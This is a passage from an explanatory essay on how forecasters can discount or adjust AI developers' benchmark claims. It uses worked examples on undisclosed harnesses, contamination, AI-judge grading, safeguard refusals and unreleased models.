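With s at 3.2 and u at zero, the new score gets a weight of 0.91 and the estimate is 40.4%. Nobody has measured u, so the forecaster has to choose it. One way is to use known limits. If Fable 5.2 had seen the ten public projects in training, that could have raised its score by as much as 4.2 points. The July harness could also have raised the score of the previous record holder, Opus 4.6, by as much as 4.2 points, if Opus 4.6 was no better than Opus 4.8. Treating each limit as a standard error and combining them gives a u of about 6 points. The weight then falls to 0.68 and the estimate to 38.1%, with an 80% interval from 31% to 45%. The level discount is about 3 points.

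The undisclosed details could also have made the score too low. Anthropic ran the test with the model's safeguards on, and the model might have scored higher at a higher effort setting, so u widens the interval in both directions.

### What would reverse the adjustment

Writing this down before new evidence arrives makes it harder to explain the evidence away. For Fable 5.2, a forecaster might record the following:

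- Confirmation that the usual human graders judged the work, in July's harness, would cut u to about 3 points and raise the estimate to 39.6%.
- An independent run that scored below 31% would suggest that the setup or the grading had inflated the result.
- If Opus 5.5 reached 31% with Fable 5.2's harness and budget, half of the lead would disappear.
- Evidence that an AI judge did the grading would bring the estimate down to 20% or less, unless someone had checked that judge on recent models.

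Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 is much smaller on AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work in Anthropic's table. Fable 5.2 scored 5 points higher on one measure and slightly lower on another. The near-doubling on the Remote Labor Index may therefore be specific to the design, video and audio projects that make up much of that index.

Better reporting would settle several of these points. Miller's recommendations cover error bars. STREAM, a standard proposed in 2025, covers what companies should disclose about tests of chemical and biological risk. The NAAIMES guide and OpenAI's playbook cover tuning and budgets, and ARC Prize publishes the cost of each run beside its score. These proposals help a forecaster gather evidence but don't specify how large a discount to apply. For Fable 5.2, the most useful additions would be each model's harness and budget, and a list of the projects it passed.

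### Starting points for other claims

Most claims don't justify this much work, so a rough starting adjustment is useful. The figures below come from particular cases, and none is an average for its type.

| Claim | First adjustment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that passed a proof checker | None for correctness | The checker tests every step. Nobody has measured how often the formal statement differs from the intended problem or the result turns out to be old. |
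| A score from the benchmark's owner on hidden tasks | None for memorised answers; up 17–48 points for long agent tasks in a bare harness | Four models on ARC-AGI-3, each with and without its provider's memory features |
| A developer's own score on a public short exam | About zero for leading models; down as much as 8 points for some small ones | Epoch AI's runs on GPQA; new school mathematics problems in 2024 |
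| A developer's own score on a public coding test | Down about 2 points if it omits tasks; no reliable figure for memorised repairs | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified |
| A developer's lead, with each model in a different harness | Remove 24–40% of the lead | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 |
| An academic method's gain over a baseline | Remove more than half of the gain; leave the new method's score alone | Claims of twofold faster training, which lost 60–90% |
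| An AI judge's score for open-ended work | Divide by 2.3–2.9 | Two models tested by the Center for AI Safety |

The last entry applies to a judge that nobody has recalibrated on recent models. Dividing probably overcorrects when scores are high. The judge's pass rate was about 11 points too high for both models. Subtracting 11 points from a score of 60% would give 49%, while dividing would give 21–26%. With only two measurements, a forecaster can't tell which correction is better.

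### When to adjust upward

Outside testers can underrate a model because of its safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Fable 5's safeguards flagged a question, most testers got a refusal. They could count it as a failure or send the question to the older Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model scored 93.18%, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. To estimate what the model knew, a forecaster would have needed to add about 38 points to the lower score. That score needed no adjustment if the forecaster wanted to know what the model would answer without a backup model.

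Using the backup creates a smaller problem, because Opus 4.8 then produces part of the score. Artificial Analysis found that the backup was used on about 8% of the tasks in its index. Safeguards seem to have lowered Fable 5.2's score much less on at least one test. On Terminal-Bench-Science, it scored 74.6%, while Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model for approved users, scored 75.3%.

Companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. OpenAI previewed o3 about four months before customers could use it, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about two months before releasing a model of the same class for general use. If the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, a lead of two to four months is about 2 to 5 points. On the Remote Labor Index, two more months of growth at the two rates used for the prior would raise 41.3% to between 46% and 54%. Nobody outside the companies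 has measured the current gap. This adjustment belongs in a forecast about the best model in existence, but a forecast about published records should include an unreleased model only if its developer is likely to publish a score in time.

The delay between a model's training and the publication of its results has a similar effect. METR's study of AI-written repairs came out in 2026, but its newest model dated from September 2025. A forecaster who treats six-month-old results as current will be about 7 points too low on Epoch's index. Dating each score by the model's release instead of the paper's publication removes most of this error. The rest comes from the time between training and release, which, if constant, shifts a trend line without changing its slope.

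### Double counting and blanket discounts

A forecaster working through a list of possible flaws can easily subtract for the same flaw twice. The estimate of 38.1% for Fable 5.2 already allows for the undisclosed harness through u, so subtracting another 4 points for the harness would count it again. The same mistake can arise through the prior. If leaked answers inflated all the scores behind a trend line, the trend already includes that inflation, and a forecaster who removes it only from the new score will see a slowdown that didn't happen.

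When one gap has several possible explanations, the deductions for them should add up to that gap. OpenAI's first score for o3 on FrontierMath was 15 points higher than Epoch AI's later one, and the difference had at least four possible causes. Deducting 15 points for each cause would count the same gap repeatedly and put the estimate far below zero.

Applying the same discount to every claim avoids this arithmetic but leaves out the evidence about each one. A 20% discount would cut Fable 5.2's 41.3% to 33%. It would also cut GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness to 50%, even though the same model scored 99.9% with memory features that any customer could use.

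A forecaster can instead start with a discount for each kind of claim and update it. Suppose she expects one company's scores on short exams to be 3 points too high, give or take 4. Independent testers then check four of those scores and find no difference on average. Each check has an error of about 3 points, so the average of the four has a standard error of 1.5 points, and her discount should fall to 0.4 points. If the checks had averaged 8 points below the company's scores, her discount should have risen to 7.4 points. She should keep a separate record for long agent tasks, because a company whose exam scores hold up may still get very different results on those tasks when someone else chooses the harness.
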